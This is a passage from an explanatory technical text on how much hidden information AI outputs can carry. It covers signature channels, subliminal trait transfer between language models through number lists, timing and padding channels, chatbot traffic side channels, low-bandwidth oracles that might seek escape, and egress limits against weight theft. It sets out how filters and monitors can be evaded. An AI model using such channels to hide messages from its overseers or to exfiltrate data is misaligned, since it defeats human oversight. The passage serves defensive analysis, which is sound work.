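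A checker can sometimes verify an answer without solving the task itself. Suppose the task is to list the prime factors of 8,633 in ascending order. The checker can easily verify the answer "89, 97" by multiplying the numbers and confirming that both are prime, and no other ascending list of primes has the same product. For larger numbers, verifying the factors is far easier than finding them.

The guarantee holds only if the checker requires an exact match. If it also accepts "89 and 97" or "89 × 97", the sender again has a choice. The capacity is also zero only for the content of a correct answer, not for its timing or for what the sender can signal by giving a wrong answer that is rejected.

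### Random values in digital signatures

A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can feasibly compute and that anyone can verify with a public key. The two schemes that Simmons analysed in 1985 accept many valid signatures for the same message. A signed message in these schemes takes about three times as many bits as the message. One third is the message, another third protects against forgery, and Simmons described the remaining third as "wasted".

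The spare third comes from a random number that the signer chooses afresh for each signature. Every permitted number produces a valid signature, so a dishonest signer can replace the random number with a hidden message. Anyone can still verify the signature, and a receiver who has the secret key can also recover the hidden message. If the signed message is 2,048 bits long, each signature could hide about 2,048 bits. The drawback for the dishonest signer is that this receiver can also forge signatures.

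*Algorithm Substitution Attacks from a Steganographic Perspective* (Berndt and Liśkiewicz, 2017) studies tampered cryptographic software whose output looks honest. If the honest software uses 10 random bits for each output, the tampered version can reliably hide at most 10 bits in it. The paper also proves a much tighter limit for attacks that work without detailed knowledge of the software, which can hide only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the key length in each encrypted message. That limit does not cover attacks tailored to one scheme, and Simmons's method shows how much more those can hide.

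Unique signatures close the channel. Each message has exactly one valid signature, so a signer who must produce a valid signature has nothing to choose, and a checker needs only the public key. Making the signing software deterministic is not enough. Such software is supposed to derive the random number from the message and the secret key by a fixed rule, but a signature made with any other permitted number is also valid, so a checker without the secret key cannot tell whether the software followed the rule. Berndt and Liśkiewicz prove that nobody can undetectably subvert a deterministic algorithm, but the checker in their model can choose the key and compare the output with the honest version's.

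### Subliminal learning

A strict format can leave a great deal of choice even when it looks safe. In *Nature* in 2026, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that language models can pass traits to one another through lists of numbers, an effect they call subliminal learning. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) describes how they instructed a "teacher", GPT-4.1, to prefer a certain animal or tree, had it produce numerical data with no reference to the preference, and then trained a "student" model on the data. The student named the teacher's favourite more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite.

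Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment on smaller open models. They instructed the teacher to love cats, for example, and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. A filter rejected every answer containing anything but three-digit numbers and separators. The student trained on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without seeing the teacher's instructions, and then answered questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), the format filter in the original experiments removed 23% to 38% of the number data, but the preferences still passed to the student.

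Filtering out suspicious content also failed to prevent the transfer. Cloud and colleagues trained one teacher model to write flawed code, after which it behaved like an internet troll and often produced numbers such as 666 and 420, according to Science in Poland's *AI models can secretly pass preferences to other systems, researchers find*. They removed the numbers with negative associations, but a student model trained on the rest also began to misbehave. The transfer occurs mainly when teacher and student start from the same model. Anna Sztyber-Betley, one of the researchers, called it "a weak effect" and said that not every paragraph of AI-generated text contains a hidden message.

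These filters removed recognisable signs of a trait but barely restricted the choice of ordinary numbers. A free choice among 1,000 three-digit numbers carries 9.97 bits. If each of the 10,000 answers contains ten such numbers, the data could carry at most about a million bits, while identifying one of 16 traits takes only 4 bits.

Banning more of the signs often moves the trait elsewhere. *A balloon effect* (Kim and Choi, 2026) tested two small models with 16 traits and six formats, making 192 combinations. In 131 of them, the teacher used some character at a certain position noticeably more often than a neutral model did. Banning that character produced a new telltale character in 102 cases. When all digits were banned, a teacher instructed to love snails wrote "snail" in its lists, and when the name was banned, it wrote fragments of the name. Bans worked better against traits that came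 from training instead of instructions. The trained teachers favoured the first fragment of the animal's name, and banning that fragment blocked that route.

A filter could also target the few tokens that carry most of the signal. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026), five tokens in each sequence accounted for about 70% of the measured difference between a model with the trait and one without it. But finding those tokens required knowing the trait and comparing the two models' probabilities, which a checker looking for an unknown trait cannot do.

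Subliminal learning is evidence that a channel exists, but the 60% figure does not measure its capacity. Capacity assumes the best possible encoding, and the teachers' numbers were not designed to carry a message. The figure also depends heavily on how the student is trained. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a training method that adds a small set of adjustable parameters to a model. Students of a teacher with a preference for wolves mentioned wolves in 50% of their answers with one size of this addition but in only 1% with a much smaller one, compared with 9% for an untrained model. The effect disappeared when the researchers adjusted all of the student's parameters. Changing the training method does not change how much information the numbers contain, so a student's failure to learn the preference does not prove that the data is clean.

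The usual test also measures only one trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) measured how training changed a student's preference for each of 30 traits. In 75% of cases, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. For example, a teacher that favoured emerald could increase the student's preference for green more than its preference for emerald. A test that measured only the preference for emerald would underestimate the transfer.

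If a training set needs random numbers, the safest source is a random number generator that the checker controls. Its numbers are independent of the teacher model, so they contain no information about the teacher's traits. Most training data, however, requires the model's judgement, and in that case the checker can remove only the choices for which it can define a canonical form.

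## Timing, length and other signals around the output

Even when a task has only one valid answer, the sender can vary the timing, size and number of its messages, and whether it sends one at all. Encryption does not hide these signals. DST Group, Australia's defence research agency, notes that message lengths, addresses and delays can carry information across an encrypted network. It agrees with Moskowitz and Kang that eliminating covert channels completely has significant operational drawbacks.

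A limit on the information in an output's content also covers signals such as timing and length only if they depend on the content alone. If a trusted program computes packet sizes from just the finished text, the data-processing inequality ensures that the sizes reveal no more about the secret than the text does. Timing rarely meets this condition, because the time a model takes can depend on the secret and an intruder on the server can delay a finished answer. Rinberg and colleagues, who check outputs by recomputing them, assume that the server has no such side channels.

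### The capacity of a noiseless timing channel

Suppose each answer takes either 1 or 2 ticks of a clock, and the receiver can always tell which. Gligor explains a method, due to Millen, that finds the capacity by counting the different sequences of answers that take exactly t ticks. Call this number N(t). Every sequence starts with either a 1-tick answer, which leaves t − 1 ticks, or a 2-tick answer, which leaves t − 2. Therefore

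N(t) = N(t − 1) + N(t − 2).

There are 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 sequences for one to five ticks, and 89 for ten. A choice among 89 sequences carries 6.5 bits, or 0.65 bits per tick. Over long periods, N(t) grows in proportion to xᵗ for some number x. Substituting xᵗ into the equation and dividing by it gives

x⁻¹ + x⁻² = 1,

so x is 1.618, the golden ratio. The capacity is log₂ 1.618 = 0.69 bits per tick. For any set of distinguishable delays t₁, t₂ and so on, the same reasoning gives

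C = log₂ x, where Σ x^(−tᵢ) = 1.

A timing channel that uses delays of 1 and 2 seconds can carry about 60,000 bits a day, although its rate is below the Orange Book's threshold of 1 bit per second.

To reach capacity, the sender has to use the faster signal more often. With delays of 1 and 2 ticks, using both signals equally often sends one bit every 1.5 ticks, or 0.67 bits per tick, which is close to capacity. The gap is larger when the delays differ more. For delays of 1 and 30 ticks, equal use gives 0.065 bits per tick, but the capacity is 0.121. *An Analysis of the Timed Z-channel* (Moskowitz, Greenwald and Kang, 1996) calculates that the best sender uses the fast signal about 92% of the time in this case. Gligor notes that a simpler formula, which assumes equal use, can underestimate the capacity after a defender has slowed only some of a system's responses.

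Extra delays also add capacity. If an answer can take any whole number of ticks, x is 2 and the capacity is 1 bit per tick. Capacity also depends on how precisely the receiver can measure time. Suppose answers take at least one second and the sender can delay them by any amount. A receiver who can distinguish only whole seconds gets at most 1 bit per second, while one who can distinguish tenths of a second gets up to 2.6. The tick should therefore be the smallest difference the receiver can measure, even if the system's own logs are coarser.

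### The effect of noise

Moskowitz and colleagues studied a channel in which noise affects only one of the two signals. In the shared-processor channel described earlier, the receiver's job takes 1 tick if the sender stays idle and 2 ticks if the sender runs a job. An unrelated third program may also submit a job, which turns an intended 1 into a 2, but nothing can turn a 2 into a 1.

Let q be the probability that a fast signal arrives late, and let p = 1 − q. Moskowitz and colleagues proved that the capacity is log₂ x, where x solves

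p q^(q/p) x^(−t₁) + x^(−t₂) = 1.

For delays of 1 and 2 ticks, this gives:

| Share of fast signals that arrive late | Capacity (bits per tick) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.49 |
| 50% | 0.18 |
| 90% | 0.028 |

A sender using one-second ticks can leak a 256-bit key in about two and a half hours, even when 90% of the fast signals arrive late.

An assessor should not rely on noise that happens to be present. According to Gligor, other programs can reduce a channel's rate by up to about 75%, but a calculation of the maximum has to ignore them because they may not be running. Similarly, network congestion may blur the timing of a model's answers during the day and disappear at night. The receiver may also know what the noise is. In an extreme example from Millen's *Covert Channel Capacity*, a machine with two states switches whenever any user enters a command. If the other users are equally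 likely to enter an odd or even number of commands, that number acts like the shared key described earlier and hides the signal only from a receiver who does not know it.

### Length and padding

An output that can have N distinguishable lengths can carry up to log₂ N bits through its length. If answers range from 1 to 1,024 tokens, the limit is 10 bits per answer. Padding answers with meaningless data lowers this limit by reducing the number of possible lengths.

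| Padding rule | Possible sizes | Limit per answer | Size of a 300-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,024 | 10 bits | 300 |
| Round up to a power of two | 11 | 3.46 bits | 512 |
| Round up to a multiple of 256 | 4 | 2 bits | 512 |
| Always 1,024 | 1 | 0 bits | 1,024 |

Rounding up to a power of two never doubles an answer's size, but rounding up to a multiple of 256 pads a one-word reply to 256 tokens. If the sender can send nothing, that counts as another possible size, so even the last rule leaves one bit.

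These limits apply to an observer who sees only the encrypted traffic. The recipient can decrypt the answer, discard the padding and count the real tokens. So length is part of the content for the recipient, and the content ceilings have to include it.

Streaming, in which the service sends each token as soon as the model produces it, lets a network observer measure far more. If a 300-token answer goes out in 300 packets, each with 16 possible sizes, the sizes can carry up to 1,200 bits. Sending the whole answer at once reduces this to the 10 bits carried by its total length.

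### Random delays and fixed release times

Suppose again that answers take 1 or 2 ticks. If a defender delays a random half of the fast answers by one tick, the channel still has a capacity of 0.18 bits per tick. Releasing every answer at exactly 2 ticks reduces the capacity to zero. In this example, switching from the random delay to the fixed release time only doubles the average extra wait for a fast answer, from half a tick to one tick.

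Random delays help even less if the sender can vary the timing by more than the defender does. A random delay of up to a tenth of a second does not hide a deliberate pause of one second. *Deterministically Deterring Timing Attacks in Deterland* (2015) notes that added noise controls timing channels only for specific workloads, and that researchers have built channels that work despite the noise.

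A carefully chosen random delay can provably limit how much an output's timing leaks. *A Framework for Differential Privacy Against Timing Attacks* (2024) describes a proposal by Haeberlen and colleagues to make running times differentially private. Changing one person's record then changes the probability of any running time by at most a factor of e^ε, for a small ε that the defender picks. By the earlier limit on how far probabilities may move, each output's timing leaks at most 1.44ε bits about that record. With ε = 0.1, the limit is about 0.14 bits per output, or 14 bits over 100 outputs.

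The added delay depends on how much the sender can vary the timing. The standard method uses random delays whose average deviation is the largest timing difference the sender can create, divided by ε. If the sender can change the finishing time by 10 seconds and ε is 0.1, the delays have to vary by about 100 seconds on average, around a constant delay long enough to keep nearly all of them above zero.

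A fixed release time avoids this calculation, but every answer has to wait as long as the slowest one, so the defender has to set a maximum running time. An answer that exceeds the maximum reveals that it was late, whether the checker sends a standard error message or nothing, so each answer can leak up to one bit instead of zero. Allowing several release times shortens the average wait but increases how much timing can reveal. With a release every 10 seconds for up to a minute, timing can carry log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits per answer, enough to leak a 256-bit key in 100 answers.

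Another approach is to make the receiver's clock less reliable. Gligor describes "fuzzy time", in which the operating system gives programs a clock that runs irregularly compared with real time. This reduced performance by 5% to 6% on one computer. Fuzzy time works only on receivers inside the system, because those outside it, such as the recipient of a letter or an observer on the network, have their own clocks.

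### Constant-rate traffic and the pump

A defender can hide the size, timing and number of messages from a network observer by sending packets of equal size at equal intervals, all day. When there is nothing to send, the packets contain meaningless data that looks the same once encrypted. This uses far more bandwidth than occasional messages need. A connection that sends a 1,500-byte packet ten times a second carries 1.3 gigabytes a day, even if the only real content is one message of a few kilobytes. The method also leaves the destination visible, so the choice of website or tool can still carry information.

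Some systems cannot completely cut the link between the two sides. The US Naval Research Laboratory designed its pump for messages that go from a less secret system to a more secret one. The less secret system needs acknowledgements that its messages have arrived, but the more secret system could encode secrets in their timing. *The Pump* (Kang, Moskowitz and Chincheck, 2005) describes the aim as minimising this threat without sacrificing performance or reliability.

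The pump sits between the two systems and stores messages in a buffer. It sends the acknowledgements itself, after random delays whose average follows the secret system's recent speed. *Characterizing the Efficacy of the NRL Network Pump* identifies the buffer and the random delays as the pump's two defences. They make it hard to signal through a single acknowledgement, but the secret system can still shift the average by slowing down for long enough. Making the delays independent of the secret system's speed would close the channel, but the buffer could then overflow and lose messages. A company that feeds outside documents to a model in a closed environment would face the same trade-off if the senders needed acknowledgements.

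The pump needs a trusted device in addition to the buffer, and Kang and colleagues report difficulties with manufacturing and certifying it.

### Predictive mitigation

Askarov, Zhang and Myers introduced predictive mitigation in 2010. The defender uses only non-secret information to predict when outputs will be ready, and releases them on that schedule. The defender holds early outputs until their scheduled time and switches to a slower schedule if one is late. An observer who knows the rules can predict every release time except when the schedule changes, so only those changes leak information.

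Suppose a system starts by releasing one output a second and doubles the interval after every missed prediction. The first miss takes at least 1 second, the second at least 2 more, the third at least 4 more, and so on. At most 16 misses fit into a day of 86,400 seconds. Each can occur at no more than 86,400 different times or not at all, so the total leakage is at most

16 × log₂ 86,401 ≈ 262 bits a day.

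Without the defence, the leakage limit at one-second precision would be 86,400 bits. The defence also makes the limit grow slowly, roughly with the square of the logarithm of time. But a sender who uses all 16 misses leaves the system with 18 hours between outputs, so a practical system needs a way to speed up again, which allows further leakage.

In *Predictive Mitigation of Timing Channels for Interactive Systems*, Zhang, Askarov and Myers adapted predictive mitigation to systems that answer requests. They report that guaranteeing a leak of at most 850 bits over 100,000 requests increased latency by about 30%. That limit averages less than a hundredth of a bit per request, but the total is still enough to leak three 256-bit keys.

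The method works best when running times are predictable. *Deterministically Deterring Timing Attacks in Deterland* argues that a practical virtual machine's workload is hard to predict, and that the method also delays outputs whose timing reveals nothing secret. Both objections apply to a language model that may write a one-line refusal or a ten-page report.

A limit on total leakage does not determine whose secrets leak. If nearly all customers' files take one second to process but those of customers with a rare illness take two, only the ill customers' files cause missed predictions. Wei, Harris and colleagues argue that predictive mitigation and fuzzy clocks protect general-purpose programs too little and too unevenly. They propose measuring the share of secret inputs that still have the worst leakage with the defence in place.

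The table compares the defences against a sender who varies timing or length deliberately.

| Defence | What it guarantees | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random delay | A lower rate, with a limit per output only if the delays match the largest difference the sender can cause | Longer waits as protection increases |
| One fixed release time | No leakage through timing if every output is ready | Every output waits for the slowest |
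| Padding to k sizes | At most log₂ k bits per message to a network observer | Extra traffic |
| Constant-rate traffic | No leakage to a network observer through size, timing or number | Continuous traffic and some delay |
| Pump | A lower rate, above zero | A buffer and a trusted device |
| Predictive mitigation | A limit on the total that grows slowly with time | About 30% more latency in one test |

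### Encrypted chatbot replies

Eavesdroppers can learn a lot from an output's timing and size, even when nobody is trying to send them anything. In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) examined chatbots that streamed their replies one token at a time. The usual encryption hides each token's letters but adds a constant number of bytes, so each packet's size reveals the token's length. Ignoring spaces, an eavesdropper would see "I have an itchy rash" as lengths of 1, 4, 2, 5 and 4.

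Many sentences fit any given sequence of token lengths. In "She has a ____ and a ____", with a four-letter noun and a five-letter one, Weiss and colleagues counted at least 880 candidates for the first blank and 905 for the second. They therefore trained a language model to infer likely sentences from the lengths, using the previous sentence as context and sample replies to learn the target chatbot's style. The attack accurately reconstructed 29% of replies and identified the topic of 55%. Services from OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Cloudflare were among those that exposed token lengths. Cloudflare responded by adding random-length padding to each token.

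McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tried to identify only the topic of a conversation, using the sizes and timing of packets. They sent 28 models 100 differently worded questions about whether money laundering is legal, each 100 times, along with 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers to pick out the money-laundering conversations from the encrypted traffic and tested them on wordings not used in training.

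The main score reaches 100% if a classifier ranks every money-laundering conversation above all conversations on other topics. The best classifiers scored at least 98% for 13 of the 28 models, and the lowest score was 71%, for Amazon's Nova Lite. Packet sizes usually revealed more than timing. For Mistral Large, a classifier using only packet sizes scored 100%, while one using only timing scored 64%. Sending tokens in batches did not remove the leak. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash sent about 55 tokens at a time, and the score was still 83.5%.

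McDonald and Bar Or also estimated how well the attack would work if only one conversation in 10,000 were about money laundering. For 17 models, they projected that an observer could find a fifth of those conversations without any false alarms. They advise caution because they extrapolated from a much smaller test. For four of these models, the projected share of alarms that are correct drops from 100% to 10.5% when the observer tries to find half of the conversations. A single false alarm among about 2,300 ordinary conversations would cause that drop.

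McDonald and Bar Or tested three fixes on GPT-4o-mini, where they worked less well than on most models. Random padding lowered the attack's score from 97.5% to 92.9%, and grouping tokens in fives lowered it from 98.2% to 94.8%. Inserting fake packets lowered it from 98.1% to 93.3% but typically doubles or triples the traffic. Grouping tokens in fives removed most of the risk for most of the other models they tested.

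OpenAI and xAI deployed fixes in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI and Microsoft chose random padding. Some other providers declined to act or did not respond. McDonald and Bar Or collected their results before the fixes. They think the risk that remains after random padding is probably too small for a practical attack with current techniques.

Leaks can also come from the way a service runs its models. Some services produce predictable tokens faster, and Carlini and Nasr (2024) used the resulting timing differences to infer information about the conversation. Other researchers inferred a translation's target language from the total response time, because some languages take more tokens. A third attack uses shared caches. A service may answer faster if it has recently processed a similar prompt, so one user can measure response times to learn what another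 user asked.

### What accidental leaks imply about a deliberate sender

These experiments show that an ordinary network observer can measure packet sizes and timing well enough to receive information, but not how much a deliberate sender could transmit. Whether a conversation is about money laundering is a yes-or-no question, so even a perfect classifier reveals at most one bit per conversation. A sender who controls the packets of a streamed reply could transmit hundreds of bits. A low score like Nova Lite's does not show that the channel is small, because a deliberate sender could choose clearer signals.

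The providers' fixes need a separate assessment for the same reason. If the model is the sender and no intruder controls the server, packet sizes depend on the model's text and on random padding that the model cannot influence. A limit on the hidden information in the text then also limits what the sizes can carry, but not what the timing can carry. If an intruder controls the server, random padding can make the leak worse, because the intruder can choose the padding lengths. Padding of 0 to 31 characters gives 32 choices, which can carry up to 5 additional bits per packet. Padding every packet to one fixed size removes this choice, and a separate gateway can enforce the size without decrypting the text.

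## Capping how many bits an output may contain

Limiting the size of an output gives the simplest provable bound on hidden information. If only k bits leave a system, they can reveal at most k bits about any secret, whatever the encoding. Unlike the entropy ceiling, this bound needs no description of ordinary text. However, the k bits must include everything the receiver can observe, and the cap is useful only for tasks that are still worth doing with k bits of output.

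### Fixed menus of answers

A company can restrict its model to choosing from a list of options that the model did not write. Suppose the model reads a customer's file and must return one of four decisions: approve, refuse, ask for more documents, or pass the case to a colleague. The decision carries at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits, whereas 300 tokens of free text could carry up to 5,100 bits at the raw ceiling of 17 bits per token.

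The limit on bits no longer holds if the model writes the menu of options after reading the file, because the wording of the options can then carry a secret. It also fails if the checker forwards the model's own text instead of its choice. Ordinary code should read the number of the chosen option, discard the rest of the model's output, and send its own copy of that option.

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed limiting the output of an "oracle", an AI that can affect the world only by answering questions. They assume that the oracle is extremely capable, wants to escape, and has at least one possible answer that would persuade or trick people into releasing it. Their "low-bandwidth oracle" can choose only from a list of answers that its designers consider safe. In the most extreme version, it answers a single question with yes or no. For more general answers,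 the designers would estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter answers.

That estimate requires a judgement about people, while the limit on leaked bits can be calculated. A short answer can also have large effects. If an oracle names the company whose shares will rise most, investors may buy those shares and make the prediction come true. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether anybody hears it or not. Schroeder de Witt objects to capacity bounds for the same reason, since one well-chosen bit can do a lot of harm.

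### Repeated answers and silence

Even if every answer in a list L is safe on its own, some pairs of answers in L × L may be dangerous. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe designers who trust messages of up to 5 bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which requires 10 bits. The designers might ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. If nobody can verify the first half before seeing the second, the two oracles can each supply half of a dangerous message. The same reasoning applies to a single oracle that cares about rewards from later questions, so Armstrong and O'Rourke require that it care only about the reward from the next question.

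Leakage adds up across users, so limiting each user to 20 yes-or-no questions does not protect a 256-bit key if 13 users cooperate. The checker therefore needs one budget for each secret, covering every user and every system that can read it, and it has to stop answering when the budget runs out. It should charge the same amount for every question, whatever the answer. Otherwise the moment the budget runs out can reveal something about earlier answers.

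If the model can decline to reply, a yes-or-no question has three outcomes and carries up to 1.58 bits. Ten such questions have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 outcomes, which raises the limit from 10 bits to 15.8. Armstrong and O'Rourke include a blank answer in their oracle's list, and an assessor should also count silence as a possible answer. Variable length adds capacity too. A field that can hold anything from 0 to 10 bits has 2,047 possible contents, so it can carry almost 11 bits.

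A default answer removes the extra outcome. If no valid answer arrives by a fixed time, the checker sends "no". The receiver cannot distinguish a missing answer from a real "no", so the limit is 1 bit again. Users cannot recognise a failure either, but the company can record it in a log that outsiders never see.

### A writer that never saw the secret

People usually want more than a menu choice. A second model can supply the prose, as the program that wrote out the standard letters did earlier, if it works from the choice alone:

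1. One model, the reader, gets the confidential file and returns the number of a menu option.
2. Ordinary code checks that the number is valid and discards everything else.
3. Another model, the writer, gets the chosen option and any material that the recipient is allowed to see, and writes the letter.

A choice among 16 options limits the leak to 4 bits beyond what the permitted material reveals, as with the 16 standard letters. The writer can still choose between "begin" and "start", but it has no way to match the word to the diagnosis. It can also vary the letter's length, layout and tone without adding to the leak. A company can therefore leave the wording to the writer without measuring its entropy.

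The separation between the reader and the writer fails if the writer's random numbers, memory or stored text come from the reader. It can also fail if both models run on one server, because an intruder there can pass the file to the writer. The two can be copies of the same model, but then the design does not protect anything the model learnt in training.

Feedback from the reader also adds bits. If the reader picks the best of eight drafts, the choice carries up to 3 bits, and if it can reject drafts until one satisfies it, the number of rejections carries more. A strict design limits the letter to the detail the menu allows. To give one of 16 reasons with each of the four decisions, the company needs 64 options and must accept a 6-bit limit.

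### Ten yes-or-no answers from a large model

A fixed menu suits decisions that can be listed in advance. For open-ended problems, *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) adapts the game Twenty Questions. Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 model tries to solve a problem, then writes ten yes-or-no questions about its solution, such as whether a certain step is correct. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 answers them, and Haiku revises its solution. The protected system can run an identical copy of Haiku to work out the questions, so only Opus's ten answers have to leave it.

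The tests used eight benchmarks: grade-school word problems (GSM8K), three parts of a competition mathematics set (MATH), graduate-level science questions (GPQA), short Python tasks (MBPP), a harder mathematics competition (AIME), and expert questions from many fields (Humanity's Last Exam). The main measure is the recovery rate, which is the share of problems Opus could solve that Haiku first got wrong and then got right. The rate ranged from 23% to 72% on the five sets that the paper classes as easier and from 7% to 38% on the three harder ones.

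Ten answers are 0.06% to 0.37% the size of Opus's full response. But Haiku also gets a second attempt and a structured way to check its work, either of which might help even without Opus's answers. As a control, Rinberg and colleagues had Haiku answer its own questions.

| Benchmark | Problems | Recovered, Haiku answering itself | Recovered, Opus answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 110 | 19.1% | 23.3% |
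| MATH, algebra | 85 | 28.6% | 27.5% |
| MATH, geometry | 51 | 28.1% | 37.3% |
| MATH, number theory | 12 | 66.7% | 72.2% |
| GPQA | 15 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| AIME | 34 | 10.8% | 6.9% |
| MBPP | 44 | 36.4% | 37.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 206 | 6.5% | 7.9% |

On algebra, GPQA and AIME, Haiku did as well or better in the control, where it used its own answers instead of Opus's. Over all 557 problems, Haiku recovered about 118 with Opus's answers and 107 with its own, so Opus's ten bits account for about 11 extra problems. The 72% at the top of the headline range comes from only 12 problems, on which the control scored 67%.

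Even that small advantage may depend on Opus seeing the correct solution, which a real system would not have. According to one passage of the paper, Opus saw the correct solution when it answered, but according to an appendix, it worked from its own. In a variant where Opus definitely used its own solution and a judge could end the exchange after five questions, average recovery was 22.0% with Opus and 21.9% without it. These averages include problems that Opus could not solve, and the judge may have lowered both figures.

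The transcripts also suggest that the questions matter more than the answers. In 31% of the recoveries, Haiku corrected its mistake even though Opus had answered "yes" to every question. In another 37%, one or two answers revealed a misunderstanding. When the protocol failed, Haiku had often checked every step of a wrong approach, or asked about side issues such as type annotations when the bug was elsewhere. Asking 100 questions instead of ten brought only small and inconsistent gains.

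A menu of possible answers would have worked far better on two of the sets. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so Opus could have sent its answer in ten bits. A GPQA question has four options, so two bits would have been enough. Haiku's questions used ten bits and recovered 7% and 40% on these two sets.

Ten yes-or-no answers still reveal at most 10 bits of what Opus knows, provided that Haiku and its questions do not depend on the secret. If a judge who knows the secret can stop the exchange after five answers, there are 2⁵ + 2¹⁰ = 1,056 possible exchanges, and the limit rises to 10.04 bits. The limit does not apply when Opus also writes the questions. That version recovered 51.5% on the Python tasks and 13.1% on Humanity's Last Exam, but Haiku cannot reproduce Opus's questions, so they must also cross the boundary, and ten free-text questions can carry far more than 10 bits.

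The protocol also requires both copies of Haiku to produce exactly the same questions, which small hardware differences can prevent. Rinberg and colleagues suggest sending the questions in through a data diode, a device that lets data pass in only one direction. Sending the answers out still takes ten bits.

### Egress limits for model weights

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a whole data centre. Ryan Greenblatt argued for such limits in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024). A model's weights are far larger than most valuable secrets, so a limit can slow their theft considerably. If the weights fill 1 terabyte (TB) and only 100 gigabytes (GB) can leave each day, stealing them takes at least ten days, even for an intruder who controls every server inside the data centre.

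The limit must leave room for customers' answers, so its usefulness depends on how much text a model writes over its lifetime compared with the size of its weights. Greenblatt expected the two to be similar for a developer's best model, because a developer that ran a model far more than this would do better to train a larger one. A rough calculation for GPT-6, then two generations away, assumed weights of 10¹⁴ bytes. Writing a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of 8 billion people would produce 8 × 10¹⁴ tokens. Compressed to 0.1 bits per token, the books would take up 10¹³ bytes, a tenth of the size of the weights.

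The result depends heavily on how well the text compresses. In a small experiment accompanying the argument, text compressed to less than 1 bit per token, but reaching 0.1 seemed unlikely without further measures. At 1 bit per token, the books would be as large as the weights. Greenblatt gave a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply force thieves to break into the building, and a 60% chance that compressing and restricting uploads would at least be a useful defence.

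Prompts do not count towards the limit because they travel inwards. A developer can reduce the outgoing data in other ways, such as keeping reasoning that users never see and drafts that the system rejects inside the data centre. Researchers who run the model heavily can work on machines next to the data centre, behind a second limit. Greenblatt suggests enforcing the limit by splitting the optical signal so that several independent devices measure it, and by using cables that physically cannot carry data faster than the limit. The measurement has to include message headers, and the timing of messages needs its own control.

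Small secrets remain exposed, because a limit of 100 GB a day is enough to send out about three billion 256-bit keys. RAND (2024), a research organisation that studied how to protect weights, points out that a model's architecture is also much smaller than its weights and could be sent out over a network or memorised by an engineer. The limit also doesn't stop an intruder from using the model where it is, which Greenblatt considers a serious problem but probably a much smaller one than theft.

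### Compressing the outgoing text

Compression does not make a compromised server any more honest. It lets the operator lower the limit without cutting off customers. In Greenblatt's design, an inner data centre holds the valuable model, and an outer one holds a weaker model that the developer can afford to lose:

1. The outer centre sends in the user's prompt and a random seed.
2. The valuable model writes the answer.
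3. The inner centre compresses the answer, using the weaker model's predictions.
4. The outer centre restores the text with its own copy of the weaker model and sends it to the user.

The third step uses arithmetic coding, which gives more likely text a shorter code. A word takes 0.15 bits if the weaker model assigned it a 90% probability, and 6.6 bits if the model assigned it 1%. On average, the code length equals the entropy of the text plus the extra bits caused by errors in the weaker model's probabilities.

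Rinberg and colleagues reduced the penalty with adapters, small add-ons that specialise a model in one subject. They sorted real chatbot conversations into topics, trained an adapter for each of ten topics, and compressed other conversations with Mistral-7B, a small open model. The text shrank to 18% of its original size without an adapter and to 10% with one chosen from the user's prompt alone. They count the original size as about 15 bits per token, so 10% is roughly 1.5 bits per token.

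This compression is lossless, so the user gets exactly the text that the large model wrote. It fails if the two centres compute even slightly different probabilities, because one wrong token spoils all the predictions after it. Correction codes, which add extra bits for repairing mismatches, can help. In a test on question-and-answer transcripts, one such method needed 0.75 bits per token, compared with a theoretical minimum of 0.45.

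Lossy compression can reduce the size further by changing the text. When Rinberg and colleagues asked Opus to rewrite its AIME solutions as succinctly as possible, the rewrites compressed to 3.9% of the original solutions' size, while the original solutions compressed to 7.3%. In similar tests with Haiku, the rewrites were 3.6 times shorter but needed nearly twice as many bits per character, because they left out stock phrases that a model can easily predict. The researchers did not test whether people found the rewrites as clear as the originals.

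Suppose a developer's weights fill 1 TB and its users receive 1 TB of text a day, which is 500 billion tokens at 2 bytes each. The table assumes that the developer sets the limit exactly at the compressed size of this text and that an intruder uses every permitted bit. The percentages come from different kinds of text, so the comparison is rough.

| Treatment of outgoing text | Share of original size | Limit per day | Least time to steal 1 TB |
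|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 GB | 1 day |
| Lossless, general model | 18% | 180 GB | 5.6 days |
| Lossless, with adapters | 10% | 100 GB | 10 days |
| Succinct rewrite, then lossless | 3.9% | 39 GB | 26 days |
| Ten yes-or-no answers | 0.06% to 0.37% | 0.6 to 3.7 GB | 9 months to 4.6 years |

The last row applies only if ten answers are enough for every reply, and in the experiments they were not. Rinberg and colleagues propose trying the questions first and using the other methods when the questions fail, but then the replies that need the other methods account for most of the traffic. If ten answers were enough for half the replies and the rest were sent at 10%, the average would be about 5% and the theft would take 20 days. A real limit also has to allow for busy periods, and setting it at twice the average traffic would halve all the theft times in the table.

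An intruder who used the whole allowance would leave nothing for customers, who would notice. Greenblatt expects that an intruder could take only a small part of it without visibly disrupting the service. With a 5% share of a 100 GB limit, the theft would take 200 days, instead of ten with the whole allowance. The 200-day figure depends on people or programs noticing the disruption, whereas the limit alone guarantees at least ten days. Recomputing outputs can also reduce the share that an intruder can use.

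### Weights compress too

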